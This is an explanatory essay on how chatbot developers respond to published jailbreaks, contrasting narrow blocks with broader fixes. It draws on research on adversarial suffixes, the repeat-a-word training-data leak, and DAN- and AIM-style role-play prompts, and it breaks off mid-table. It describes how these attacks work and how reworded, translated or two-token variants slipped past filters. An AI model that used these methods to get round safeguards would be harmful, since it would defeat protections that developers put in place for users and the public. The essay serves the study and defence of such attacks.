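# Blocking published jailbreak prompts without fixing the weakness behind them

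## What it means to block a prompt and what it means to fix a weakness

Companies that run chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with weapons or malware. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a whole conversation, that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. People have shared jailbreaks on social media since ChatGPT was first released, and researchers publish them too, often after warning the company. Once a jailbreak is public, the developer can block that particular prompt or try to find and fix the weakness that made it work. At first, outsiders cannot tell which the developer has done, because the published prompt fails either way.

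### The layers of defence

The first layer of protection is in the model itself. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of documents, and it can then write about almost anything in them. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests is called refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes the usual method, in which people or other AI models rate answers and the model is trained towards the ones they prefer. This produces a set of tendencies spread through the model, with no list of forbidden topics that an engineer could edit.

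Safety classifiers are models, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that judge whether a text is harmful and block it if so. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) describes the usual order, in which one classifier screens the request before the main model sees it, the main model may then refuse by itself, and a classifier can screen the answer before the user sees it. The two ready-made classifiers tested there protected a Llama model only weakly. An automated attack called PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, still succeeded more than half the time. One of the classifiers also caused many more refusals of harmless questions.

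A classifier that checks only the answer can miss harmful content that is recognizable only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got a model to refer to sensitive chemicals as "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent without the instruction. The team, all at the AI company Anthropic, replaced the input filter with a classifier that repeatedly evaluates the answer together with the request as the model writes.

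Account monitoring works over a longer period. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company protects its Astra model with trained refusals, classifiers and a later search of usage for signs of abuse, and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher-risk. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a similar combination for Claude Fable 5 and calls it "defense in depth", a term from security engineering. No single layer is reliable, but an attacker has to get past all of them.

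After a disclosure, the developer can act at any of these points or at others. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), which sorts defences by stage, also includes cleaning the training data, altering the user's prompt before the model receives it, and steering the model's internal computation while it answers. These choices have different side effects. Retraining changes the model that every customer uses, and *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) notes that it can be costly and can affect unrelated behaviour. A filter sits outside the model, so the developer can change it without changing the model. Suspending an account stops one person from using the prompt but doesn't stop anyone else who has read it.

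### Exploit and weakness

An exploit is a particular prompt that takes advantage of a weakness. The weakness, which security engineers call a "vulnerability", is the property of the model or its filters that lets a whole group of jailbreaks work. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, which describes how ChatGPT revealed memorised text when asked to repeat a word forever, explains the difference with an example from databases. Suppose a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a user name straight into a database command. A visitor can then type an instruction that deletes a table of records. A firewall that drops every message containing the words "drop table" would stop this attack, but the site would still treat visitors' text as commands, and other wordings would do the same damage. To repair the weakness, the owner has to rewrite the program so that it keeps visitors' text separate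 from commands.

The analogy is imperfect because a programmer can point to the faulty line in the website's code, but nobody can do that with a language model. Engineers have to infer the weakness from the prompts that succeed, and they can describe it narrowly or broadly. They might say that the model can be jailbroken with one particular character, with role play in general, or with any instruction that makes refusing awkward. Each description suggests a different repair, so it is more useful to ask what range of prompts a repair covers than whether it fixes the true flaw.

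A variant is a prompt that uses the same technique in another form, produced by paraphrase, small edits or a new automated search. A surface patch stops the published prompt, but most variants still work. After a broader fix, most new variants also fail, including those people write to get around it. Both definitions depend on results rather than the developer's intent, because a developer who tries to block a technique but trains on too few examples may block only one wording of it.

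### Five levels of response

In an invented example, someone posts a page-long prompt that asks a chatbot to play the computer of a smugglers' ship, a character that has no rules and never refuses the captain. The prompt leaves a blank for the captain's question. It works for many kinds of questions, including how to make a lethal toxin, which is the one that alarms the developer.

The narrowest response is to block the text itself. The developer stores the prompt, or a hash of it (a short code computed from its characters), and rejects any message that matches. This blocks people who copy the published prompt unaltered, but not anyone who renames the ship in it, because changing even one letter produces a different hash. It blocks almost no harmless requests, except when someone such as a journalist pastes in the whole prompt to ask how it works. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of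 AI*, from October 2025, lists blocklists and hash-matching among guardrails but doesn't tie either to jailbreaks.

To cover close rewordings, the developer can generate a few hundred versions of the post and train a classifier, or the model itself, to refuse them all. Renaming the ship, swapping synonyms or adding spelling mistakes then no longer gets the prompt through, and perhaps neither does translating it into French. But the trick works again if someone replaces the ship's computer with a disgraced chemistry professor in a prison drama. The training also leads to refusals for people playing a text adventure on a similar ship, because their opening message resembles the jailbreak, even though their questions are about cargo.

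A response at the level of the technique covers the professor and also characters nobody has thought of yet. The developer trains the model to keep its rules whatever part it plays, or trains a classifier to recognise requests to play a character that has no rules. Neither method stops attacks that use no character, such as a request in code. Both can also block more harmless requests, because novelists write villains and drama students rehearse them. Wei and colleagues found what looks like a real case in Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model of April 2023. With the most effective public role-play prompt they tried, GPT-4 answered 75% of 32 harmful requests. Claude v1.3 answered none, with that prompt or any other role-play prompt they tried. They cite evidence that Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful role play. Claude also refused a harmless control question when it came inside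 the same role plays, and it still answered 84% of the harmful requests when they used a combination of other techniques.

The fourth level blocks requests by subject rather than by form. A classifier checks for help with making toxins, regardless of the apparent speaker or style, so it can stop the ship's computer, the professor and the request in code, provided it can recognise what the exchange is about. It does not stop the same role play when the captain asks for a phishing email. This level covers many techniques but only one subject, unlike the third, which covers a single technique on any subject.

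A broad block hinders people who work near the forbidden subject, in this case toxicologists, pharmacology students and perhaps crime writers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a different model, Opus 5. Much simpler questions can be affected too. In June 2026, the Understanding AI newsletter article *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that "What is protein?" had triggered a switch to a less capable model, though the same question soon went through normally. Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, so that a prompt that slips slightly past the boundary still yields nothing dangerous. In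 a follow-up post on its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests from prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, down to benign ones, such as debugging, and says that it blocks a large fraction of the low-risk requests in between.

The last level is to remove the capability. If the model never learned how to make the toxin, or has lost the knowledge, no role play can bring it out. Developers could filter the pretraining data or try unlearning, which is further training to erase particular knowledge. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* lists data cleaning among defences at the training stage, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, lists unlearning as a kind of safety training. Removal would stop every variant of the toxin request, though the captain could still get the phishing email. It would also permanently deny the toxicologist an answer, since a developer cannot give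 trusted users access to knowledge the model lacks. By contrast, Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to selected partners doing defensive security work, so the blocks on Fable 5 leave the capability in place.

### Two causes of the weakness

Wei and colleagues proposed two possible reasons why a model that has learned to refuse a question would answer it for a ship's captain. Their account is early but still useful.

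They called the first weakness "competing objectives". Developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The smugglers' ship prompt does this by surrounding the harmful question with detailed, apparently harmless instructions about staying in character. Training has penalised the model for ignoring instructions like these, and once it has started speaking as the computer, a sudden refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text.

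Wei and colleagues tested the idea with a simpler attack, which told the model to open its answer with a phrase that a refusal would rarely follow. GPT-4 answered 22% of the harmful requests. When they changed the opening to "Hello!", which a refusal could easily follow, it answered 6%, close to the 3% it answered when given the requests alone. They traced the conflict to the training method. The formula used to train InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 built on, rewards answers that raters like, but also penalises the model for drifting far from its earlier version and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Safety is therefore one of several goals in the formula, and a prompt can give the others more weight.

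The second cause, mismatched generalisation, arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model acquires abilities it has not been taught to use safely. One example is reading Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand requests in Base64. GPT-4 could, and it answered 34% of the harmful ones when the prompt asked for a reply in the same encoding. Its training to refuse harmful requests had apparently not carried over to Base64. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves and might widen the gap between what models can do and what safety training covers.

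These remain hypotheses, because the three researchers could not see the companies' training data and say they had only indirect confirmation. They also counted any on-topic answer as a success without checking its quality, and the models date from 2023. Still, the hypotheses would explain why narrow repairs work poorly. Blocking the smugglers' ship prompt does not resolve the conflict between obedience and safety, and adding Base64 to the safety training does not cover the other encodings that the model can read.

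### Whether every repair is only a patch

If the causes lie this deep, someone may object that there is no real difference between a patch and a fix. They could cite Anthropic, which says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues, who say that no defence is perfect and that attackers usually find new ways round defences that used to work. On this view, all five levels are patches of different sizes, and it is unfair to criticise a company for choosing a small one.

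The premise is probably right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. A repair that stops nine variants in ten differs from one that stops only the original, and testers can measure the difference by counting the new variants that still succeed or by estimating how much work an attacker needs. Cunningham and colleagues found about 0.019 serious breaches per thousand attack queries for an older pair of classifiers and 0.009 for the newer design. The second figure rests on two breaches in 226,000 queries, so chance may account for part of the gap. Testers can also measure how much money an attack costs. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that, under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Models also differ in how often they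 themselves refuse. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The industry has started to grade jailbreaks in a similar way. Anthropic published a draft severity scale with its follow-up post. One of the scale's four scores is breadth, the number of distinct attack tasks for which the same technique works. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed its own rating, which includes a jailbreak's scope.

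Part of the objection holds. No natural line separates a surface patch from a broader fix, and "most variants" is a convention. The share of variants blocked also depends on who picks them. A developer that tests a repair on the same rewordings it used in training will find nearly complete coverage even at the second level, so the test needs variants the developer had not seen when it made the change. It also needs harmless requests, since a chatbot that refused all role play would block every version of the smugglers' ship prompt. Canesse and colleagues therefore give a patch two separate scores, one for the harmful variants it stops and one for the similar but harmless prompts it still lets the model answer.

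## Two disclosures of 2023 and what developers blocked

In the second half of 2023, two overlapping teams of researchers told AI companies about attacks on their chatbots and then published the attacks. One was a method for generating jailbreaks automatically. The other was a prompt that made ChatGPT reveal text from its training data. The second is a data leak rather than a jailbreak, but there is a much clearer record of what OpenAI blocked.

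### Jailbreaks found by automated search

An adversarial suffix is a string, often unreadable, that a user adds to the end of a forbidden request to make a model more likely to comply. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, showed that a computer can find such strings automatically. Earlier jailbreaks had mostly depended on someone thinking up a clever scenario.

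The search needs an open model, one whose weights (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download. With the weights, a program can calculate how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing, and estimate how swapping one token (a word or piece of a word) of the suffix for another would change that likelihood. The program tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and starts again, for 500 rounds in the main experiments. Like the opening phrase that Wei and colleagues prescribed by hand, the suffix is meant to get the model past the point where it would refuse.

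The team ran the search against 25 harmful requests at once to find one suffix that works for many requests. A suffix found this way on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, also worked on 84 of 100 requests that the search had not used.

The search starts from arbitrary text and makes some of its choices at random, so a second run produces a different suffix. On the project's website, Zou and colleagues say that the method can produce "a virtually unlimited number of such attacks". A developer could therefore block every published suffix without noticeably reducing the number available to attackers.

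The researchers could not run the search on ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard because the companies keep those models' weights secret. Instead, they searched on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the results on the companies' models with 388 new requests. The success rates were as follows.

| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
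| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as answered if at least one of the four strings worked, which is reasonable because an attacker needs only one success. The PaLM 2 figures favor the attack more than the others do, because the team sampled eight answers and counted a success if any complied. Elsewhere the paper gives slightly higher rates for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%. One of the researchers raised the GPT-3.5 rate further by spending up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed, and got nearly all of them answered.

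Surprisingly, a string tuned to one company's model works on another's. This may be partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which makes it partly a copy of ChatGPT. Researchers who attack image-recognition systems have long known that attacks carry over well between a model and its copies. Copying would explain the high success rate on GPT-3.5, but not why the strings also worked on Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Zou and colleagues suggest that models trained on similar text may share some weaknesses.

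The low rate for Claude 2 is hard to interpret because Claude's chat website seemed to filter requests before the model saw them. The researchers thought this might have lowered their success, though they got at least one request past the filter by starting with a word game that replaced the key terms. All the rates in the table come from 2023 models, so they do not show how today's chatbots would respond.

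### What happened to the published strings

The companies had little warning. Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that the researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the method the same week they published it. Zou and colleagues say they also told Meta. They published some of the suffixes and withheld others.

The researchers expected the companies to block what they had published. They wrote on their website that "some of the exact strings" would probably stop working after a time because of the advance disclosure, but that nobody knew how to deal with the underlying problem. Zico Kolter, a member of the team, told Metz that there was no obvious solution because anyone could quickly produce an endless series of such attacks.

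The companies replied to the press in general terms. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Metz that the company was consistently working to make its models more robust against adversarial attacks. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic said that the company was researching ways to thwart such attacks and that more work remained. Google said it had already built guardrails into Bard "like the ones posited by this research" and would keep improving them. It told SC Magazine that it kept fine-tuning a "Bard Safety Classifier" to detect such attacks and also trained the model against malicious prompts. In these statements, none of the companies mentioned making a change because of the published strings.

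Two press reports suggest that developers blocked some of the published prompts. About a week after publication, Popular Science's *Researchers found a command that could 'jailbreak' chatbots like Bard and GPT* stated that many of the specific examples had stopped working, but did not say who had tried them or on which chatbot. SC Magazine wrote more cautiously that many of the methods "may now be closed off".

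Even if the strings did fail, developers may not have blocked them deliberately. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes worked better on other companies' models during the first half of the search, then got worse as the search fitted them too closely to the open models. Strings this fragile might stop working after an unrelated routine update.

The other half of the claim, that new suffixes still worked, needs a separate test. Popular Science considered it very unlikely that the companies had blocked every suffix, but inferred this from the number of possible strings. A tester would have to generate new suffixes by the same method and send both these and the published ones to the same chatbot on the same day. If only the new ones worked, the developer made a surface patch. If both sets failed, the developer made a broader change, or the chatbot changed in some other relevant way.

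### Filters for improbable text

A developer who cannot list every suffix can screen for improbable text, since most suffixes tend to be a jumble of word fragments and punctuation that nobody would normally write. Language models estimate how likely each token is to follow the ones before it, so the developer can use a small model to measure how improbable a message is and block it above some threshold.

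The usual measure is perplexity. For a message of *n* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading the earlier ones,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose ordinary prose scores about 20 and a suffix about 5,000. A 20-token request with a 20-token suffix would then score about 316 and stand out. But if an attacker put the same suffix in a message with 380 tokens of ordinary prose, the score would fall to about 26, close to normal. To catch the suffix, the filter would have to score short stretches of the message separately.

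Scoring short stretches causes problems for other users, because plenty of harmless text is improbable too. Someone might paste in a list of part numbers or an error log, or write in a language the scoring model predicts poorly. A lower threshold catches more suffixes but also blocks more of these messages.

This kind of filter is still broader than a list of banned strings, because it can stop a suffix that no one has generated yet if the attacker hasn't tried to disguise it. It does nothing against fluent attacks, because it measures only whether a message resembles ordinary writing. The smugglers' ship prompt would pass, and so would most of the rewordings that PAIR produces, since another language model writes them. An attacker can also change the suffix search to favour probable tokens, though the search would probably take longer. Zou and colleagues noticed that some of their suffixes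 contained readable instructions even without this change, and that searching across several models and requests seemed to make this more common.

They were pessimistic about detectors in general. They wrote that such detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition because attackers learned to fool the detector and the model together. They expected the same with language models, and saw the word game that got past Claude's filter as a first sign.

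A filter for improbable text would also miss the second attack of 2023. When a message repeats one word hundreds of times, the next word is very easy to predict, so the perplexity is low.

### The prompt that made ChatGPT leak its training data

In July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, noticed while working on another paper that ChatGPT sometimes behaved oddly if a prompt made it repeat a word. At the end of the month his team found that the odd output included long passages from The Pile, a public collection of text often used for training. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix.

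In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a single word forever. It did so for a while, then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. They call this "divergence", in which the model stops behaving like a chatbot and goes back to continuing internet-style text, as it would have before its chat training.

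OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the team needed another way to tell memorised text from plausible text the model had made up. They collected nine terabytes of public web text and looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that appeared word for word in both the collection and the model's output. To choose that length, they checked news articles written after a large public training set was complete. Apart from direct quotations, those articles never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with the set, and the team doubled that figure to be safe.

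The researchers recovered more than ten thousand memorised passages for about $200. The prompt made ChatGPT emit such text about 150 times as often as it normally did. One response contained a real email address and telephone number. ChatGPT had appeared to memorise almost nothing in the usual tests, and the researchers concluded that its chat training had hidden this memorisation from anyone who tested only the finished product.

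Their accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, identifies two weaknesses. The model had memorised a significant part of its training data, and repetition could push it out of its chatbot behaviour. The post explains that OpenAI could easily block the published prompt by training the model to refuse endless repetition or by filtering out prompts that repeat a word many times. Either change would leave both weaknesses in place, and someone else might exploit them with a prompt that looked nothing like the published one.

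### What OpenAI blocked

Outsiders found blocks soon after publication. The news site 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that its own attempt failed and produced a summary that read "Repeating ‘poem’ request denied". The article says that, according to the researchers, OpenAI had patched the problem. In their disclosure statement, however, Nasr and colleagues say only that they had allowed 90 days for a repair and believed it was now safe to publish.

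In early December, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT now flagged such requests as breaking OpenAI's rules. The Indian magazine Business Today then asked ChatGPT to repeat "dog" 505 times and got an error message, although OpenAI's written rules did not specifically forbid this (Chakravarti, 2023, *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat a word*). The block therefore extended beyond the published prompt to at least one other word and a limited number of repetitions.

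The best evidence on how far the blocking went comes from Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at Dropbox, which builds products on OpenAI's models. Dropbox found in April 2023 that long repetitions could make these models ignore their instructions, but did not yet know that repetitions could also make them leak training data. In *Bye Bye Bye*, the two engineers describe later tests through OpenAI's API, the interface that other companies' software uses.

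On 4 January 2024, the API refused a prompt that repeated a single token many times in a row. Four days later, the engineers repeated a two-token string, and GPT-3.5 diverged as before. Its answer included several sentences from a programming tool's documentation. With another two-token string, GPT-4 produced a passage from the Book of Genesis. Nasr and colleagues had written that, as far as they knew, their attack worked on only one of the production models they had tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

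OpenAI had apparently filtered the form of repetition that the paper emphasised. The difference between one token and two has little to do with what a user sees. Breitenbach and Wood point out that OpenAI's software counts "accomplishment" as one token with a space before it and three without.

Dropbox reported its findings on 24 January, and OpenAI confirmed them. On 29 January, Dropbox's engineers found that the API refused their two-token string as well. OpenAI had widened its filter, but the filter still checked only for repetition.

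The engineers also tried prompts that asked for repetition but contained none. In January, GPT-4 was asked to repeat a two-word phrase forever and continued for more than ten minutes. The engineers reported this as a way to waste computing power and did not say that it leaked any data. OpenAI did not confirm the behavior as a bug but added a time limit on the server.

These tests are stronger evidence than anything reported about the suffixes because they come with dates, model names and prompts, but they are only a few examples, without success rates. The longest run that GPT-3.5 copied from the programming documentation was 43 tokens, below the 50 that Nasr and colleagues required, although four separate runs matched the same page. GPT-4 did not produce the Genesis passage every time, and its wording differed slightly from the published translation. Breitenbach and Wood are also inconsistent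 about when OpenAI introduced the first filter. They say in one place that it came after the November paper, and in another that it was already there when the paper came out.

Case reports like these do not measure what a repair achieved. That would require sending the same prompts many times to an unchanging version of the system just before the repair and to another just after it. Outsiders can rarely do this, because they usually learn of a change once it has happened. They also cannot see the developer's code, so they cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a filter, further training or both. OpenAI may have been working on memorisation at the same time without saying so. The Dropbox tests show that the January filter missed a close variant, but not why OpenAI had drawn it so narrowly.

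### The weakness behind the repetition

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) later studied why repetition derails open models. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, they traced the problem to attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a model gives each earlier token. Models typically give a very large weight to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an "attention sink" and believe it helps models write fluently.

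The sink forms when the model's first attention layer marks the first token of the text and a later neuron responds by greatly amplifying that token's internal signal. Later layers then attend heavily to that token. When the team switched off the responsible neurons in Llama 2, the signal shrank for both the first token and repeated tokens.

Repeating a token disrupts the first step. Yona and colleagues prove that as more copies of a token follow a fixed set of instructions, the model's representation of the last copy becomes indistinguishable from its representation of that token alone. This happens because the instructions' share of the attention shrinks towards zero as the copies multiply. If the layer spread its attention evenly, for instance, ten tokens of instructions would receive only about 2% of it after 500 copies. The model then marks each repeated token as if it were the first,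 later layers give these tokens far too much weight, and the output goes wrong. In Llama 2, 500 repetitions were enough to show the effect.

If this explanation is right, exact repetition is unnecessary. The team built a "cluster attack" from different tokens that the first layer handles similarly, and it also disrupted the models. They note that it would get past "surface level defenses" that look only for repetition. OpenAI's January 2024 filter seems to have been such a defence, but the team experimented on open models such as Llama and Mistral, so it is unknown whether the cluster attack would have worked on ChatGPT.

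Yona and colleagues also designed a small correction to the mechanism itself. They report that it largely prevents both the original divergence and the cluster attack without making the model worse at other tasks. The correction comes much closer to a broad fix than a filter does, because it also covers an attack with no repeated token. However, it required access to the model's weights and finding the few components responsible, which is an unusual advantage. It also addresses only divergence, so a corrected model still contains whatever text it has memorised.

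Other attacks can also extract that text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's chat training, and reports using them to recover thousands of training examples from commercial products including ChatGPT. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests in August and September 2025 of whether commercial models would reproduce copyrighted books. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was comparatively resistant, since it took many more attempts to get started and eventually refused to continue. The paper still concludes that memorised text could leak from commercial models, even with safeguards both in the model and in the system around it.

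## Role-play prompts tested again as chatbots were updated

OpenAI sells access to dated versions of its models, called snapshots, and keeps older ones available for a time after releasing a new one. Researchers can therefore try the same jailbreak on the old and new versions, a comparison missing from the reports on suffixes and repeated words. Several teams did this with role-play prompts in 2023 and 2024. The newest model they tested was the November 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots.

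When a known prompt stops working on a newer version, the developer may have blocked it, but there are other possible causes. General retraining may have made the model more cautious about everything, or less likely to follow long instructions. The product name may now refer to a new model with different abilities. Or the model may behave as before, but the researchers have changed how they score answers. The studies differ in which of these causes they can rule out.

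### DAN and its successors

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a prompt that asks ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules and repeatedly says that the rules don't apply. In some versions, the character loses points for refusing. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces the prompt to a Reddit post of 8 January 2023.

The researchers collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, relying mostly on users' labels. Three people then independently classified a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

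The team counted how many single-character changes would turn one jailbreak prompt into another, and grouped those that were close. Most of the 131 groups were small and short-lived. The eleven largest lasted 208 days on average and spread across seven forums or websites. One of them consists of DAN and its close variants. Another appeared a month after DAN. Its prompts are about twice as long and add techniques such as claiming that ChatGPT has a special developer mode.

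People kept revising these prompts. One Discord user refined and posted 36 of them over 250 days. Jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI released new versions. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection.

Some prompts, however, kept working after they were published. Shen and colleagues found five that succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

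The DAN group stopped spreading in October 2023, and the team suggests that continued patching may have been the reason. Their own tests don't fit the timing well, because the June version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks barely better than the March version. The version that did resist them came out on 6 November, after the last DAN prompt in the collection. ChatGPT's website may have had protections that the tested versions lacked, or users may have moved on to the longer prompts.

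Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, compared four numbered versions of DAN. They combined each version with 40 questions on topics OpenAI's rules barred, and asked each question five times. ChatGPT always answered questions on two of the eight topics, political campaigning and government decisions, with or without a jailbreak, so the last column leaves those topics out.

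| Version | Listed creation date | Successes out of 200 | Successes out of 150 on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | 25 February 2023 | 93 | 43 |
| DAN 7.0 | 25 February 2023 | 196 | 146 |
| DAN 8.6 | 25 February 2023 | 197 | 147 |
| DAN 9.0 | 6 March 2023 | 200 | 150 |

Liu and colleagues attribute DAN 5.0's low success rate to OpenAI having noticed the older patterns and started to ban them. That may be true, but they tested all four versions in the same period and had no earlier success rate for DAN 5.0, so it may have been a weaker prompt from the start. Three of the four versions also have the same listed date, so the table is poor evidence about the effect of a prompt's age. It does show that whatever stopped DAN 5.0 most of the time had almost no effect on the other versions.

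The jailbreaks' success also varied by model. In the study's full test, the 78 jailbreaks succeeded in 87% of attempts on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. A prompt can therefore work less often when a user switches models, even if nobody has blocked it.

### The updates of spring 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their tests put sensitive questions inside AIM, a well-known role-play prompt that gives the model an amoral character. GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June.

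The fall for GPT-4 probably came from a change in GPT-4 itself, or in protection that applied only to GPT-4. A change in scoring cannot easily explain it, since the team applied the same measure to both versions. A filter in front of both models that recognised the text of AIM is also an unlikely cause, because it would have protected GPT-3.5 too.

That change may have had nothing to do with AIM. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had also become less willing to answer sensitive questions in general, and worse at following instructions. When they asked it whether a number was prime and told it to reason step by step, the March version wrote 638 characters on average. The June version wrote about four, usually just the answer, and accuracy fell from 84% to 51%.

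A role-play prompt depends on the model obeying a long list of instructions despite its safety training, a conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. A model that no longer follows an instruction to show its reasoning may also be quicker to drop a character. OpenAI could have weakened AIM this way by accident or trained GPT-4 against role-play jailbreaks on purpose, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

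An apparent fix reported the same year is even harder to interpret. In February 2023, Kang and colleagues described a way to hide a forbidden request inside a programming exercise. Zhang, Shen and colleagues later tried the method and reported in *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) that ChatGPT spelled out the hidden request, identified it as harmful and declined. They thought OpenAI had "likely fixed" the weakness in an update.

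Zhang and colleagues worked mainly with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which did not exist when Kang and colleagues published. The attack could therefore have failed because the model was new, even if nobody had repaired the weakness. Zhang and colleagues give one example of the failed attack and no success rates, so differences in wording or scoring between the two papers could also have affected the result.

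General caution is a less likely explanation. In another of their tests, GPT-4 answered all 20 requests for insults, while GPT-3.5 sometimes declined. Newer jailbreaks shared online also still worked on ChatGPT. Zhang and colleagues remarked that such prompts are usually easy to identify and patch through updates.

### The version of November 2023

Shen and colleagues ran a much larger test. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics that OpenAI's policy barred. From each of the eleven large groups, they chose five jailbreaks, including the earliest, the latest and the most typical. They asked all 390 questions five times with each of the 55 jailbreaks, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt succeeded only if the model answered the question, so a general description of the subject did not count. They also tested 129 jailbreaks from smaller groups.

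These are the success rates on three snapshots of GPT-3.5.

| Version | Question alone | Large groups, average | Large groups, best prompt | Smaller groups, average | Smaller groups, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The rate for questions alone is high because GPT-3.5 readily answered questions on some barred topics, such as political lobbying and legal advice. On illegal activities, the March version answered only 5% of questions asked alone, but 52% when a jailbreak was added.

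The jailbreaks' success rates changed very little between March and June, which agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for AIM on GPT-3.5. They fell sharply in November, when 39 of the 55 jailbreaks from the large groups succeeded less than 10% of the time, including some that had been among the most effective.

The November model seems to have reacted to the jailbreaks rather than to the questions inside them. If it had become more cautious in general, or if the team had started to score answers more strictly, the rate in the column for plain questions should have fallen too, but it stayed at about 41%. The model was four times as likely to answer a question asked plainly as the same question inside a typical jailbreak.

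The team found further support for this when they put harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, into the prompts that no longer worked. The model still refused, whereas a model that had only become better at recognising harmful requests would have answered. Claude v1.3 had shown the same side effect in the tests by Wei and colleagues.

Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI may have added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Their results make a change aimed at jailbreaks much more likely than the other explanations, but do not show whether it was a filter or further training.

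The prompts from smaller groups were slightly less effective than the popular ones in March and June, but slightly more effective in November. Three of them, two from Discord and one from the website FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. This pattern is consistent with OpenAI having worked mainly from widely shared jailbreaks, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the averages is only six percentage points.

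### The same prompts, lightly reworded

Next, the team reworded the jailbreaks and sent them to the November version. They machine-translated the prompts into Chinese and back into English. They also had an older version of GPT-3.5 paraphrase them, using two different instructions, and added random typing errors with another program. The results are the most direct evidence from this period on whether a developer had blocked known prompts without fixing the weakness behind them.

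| Form of the jailbreak | Average success rate | Rewordings needed, on average | Best prompt's success rate | Rewordings needed for the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3% | – | 47.7% | – |
| Translated and translated back | 34.4% | 8.8 | 60.0% | 3.3 |
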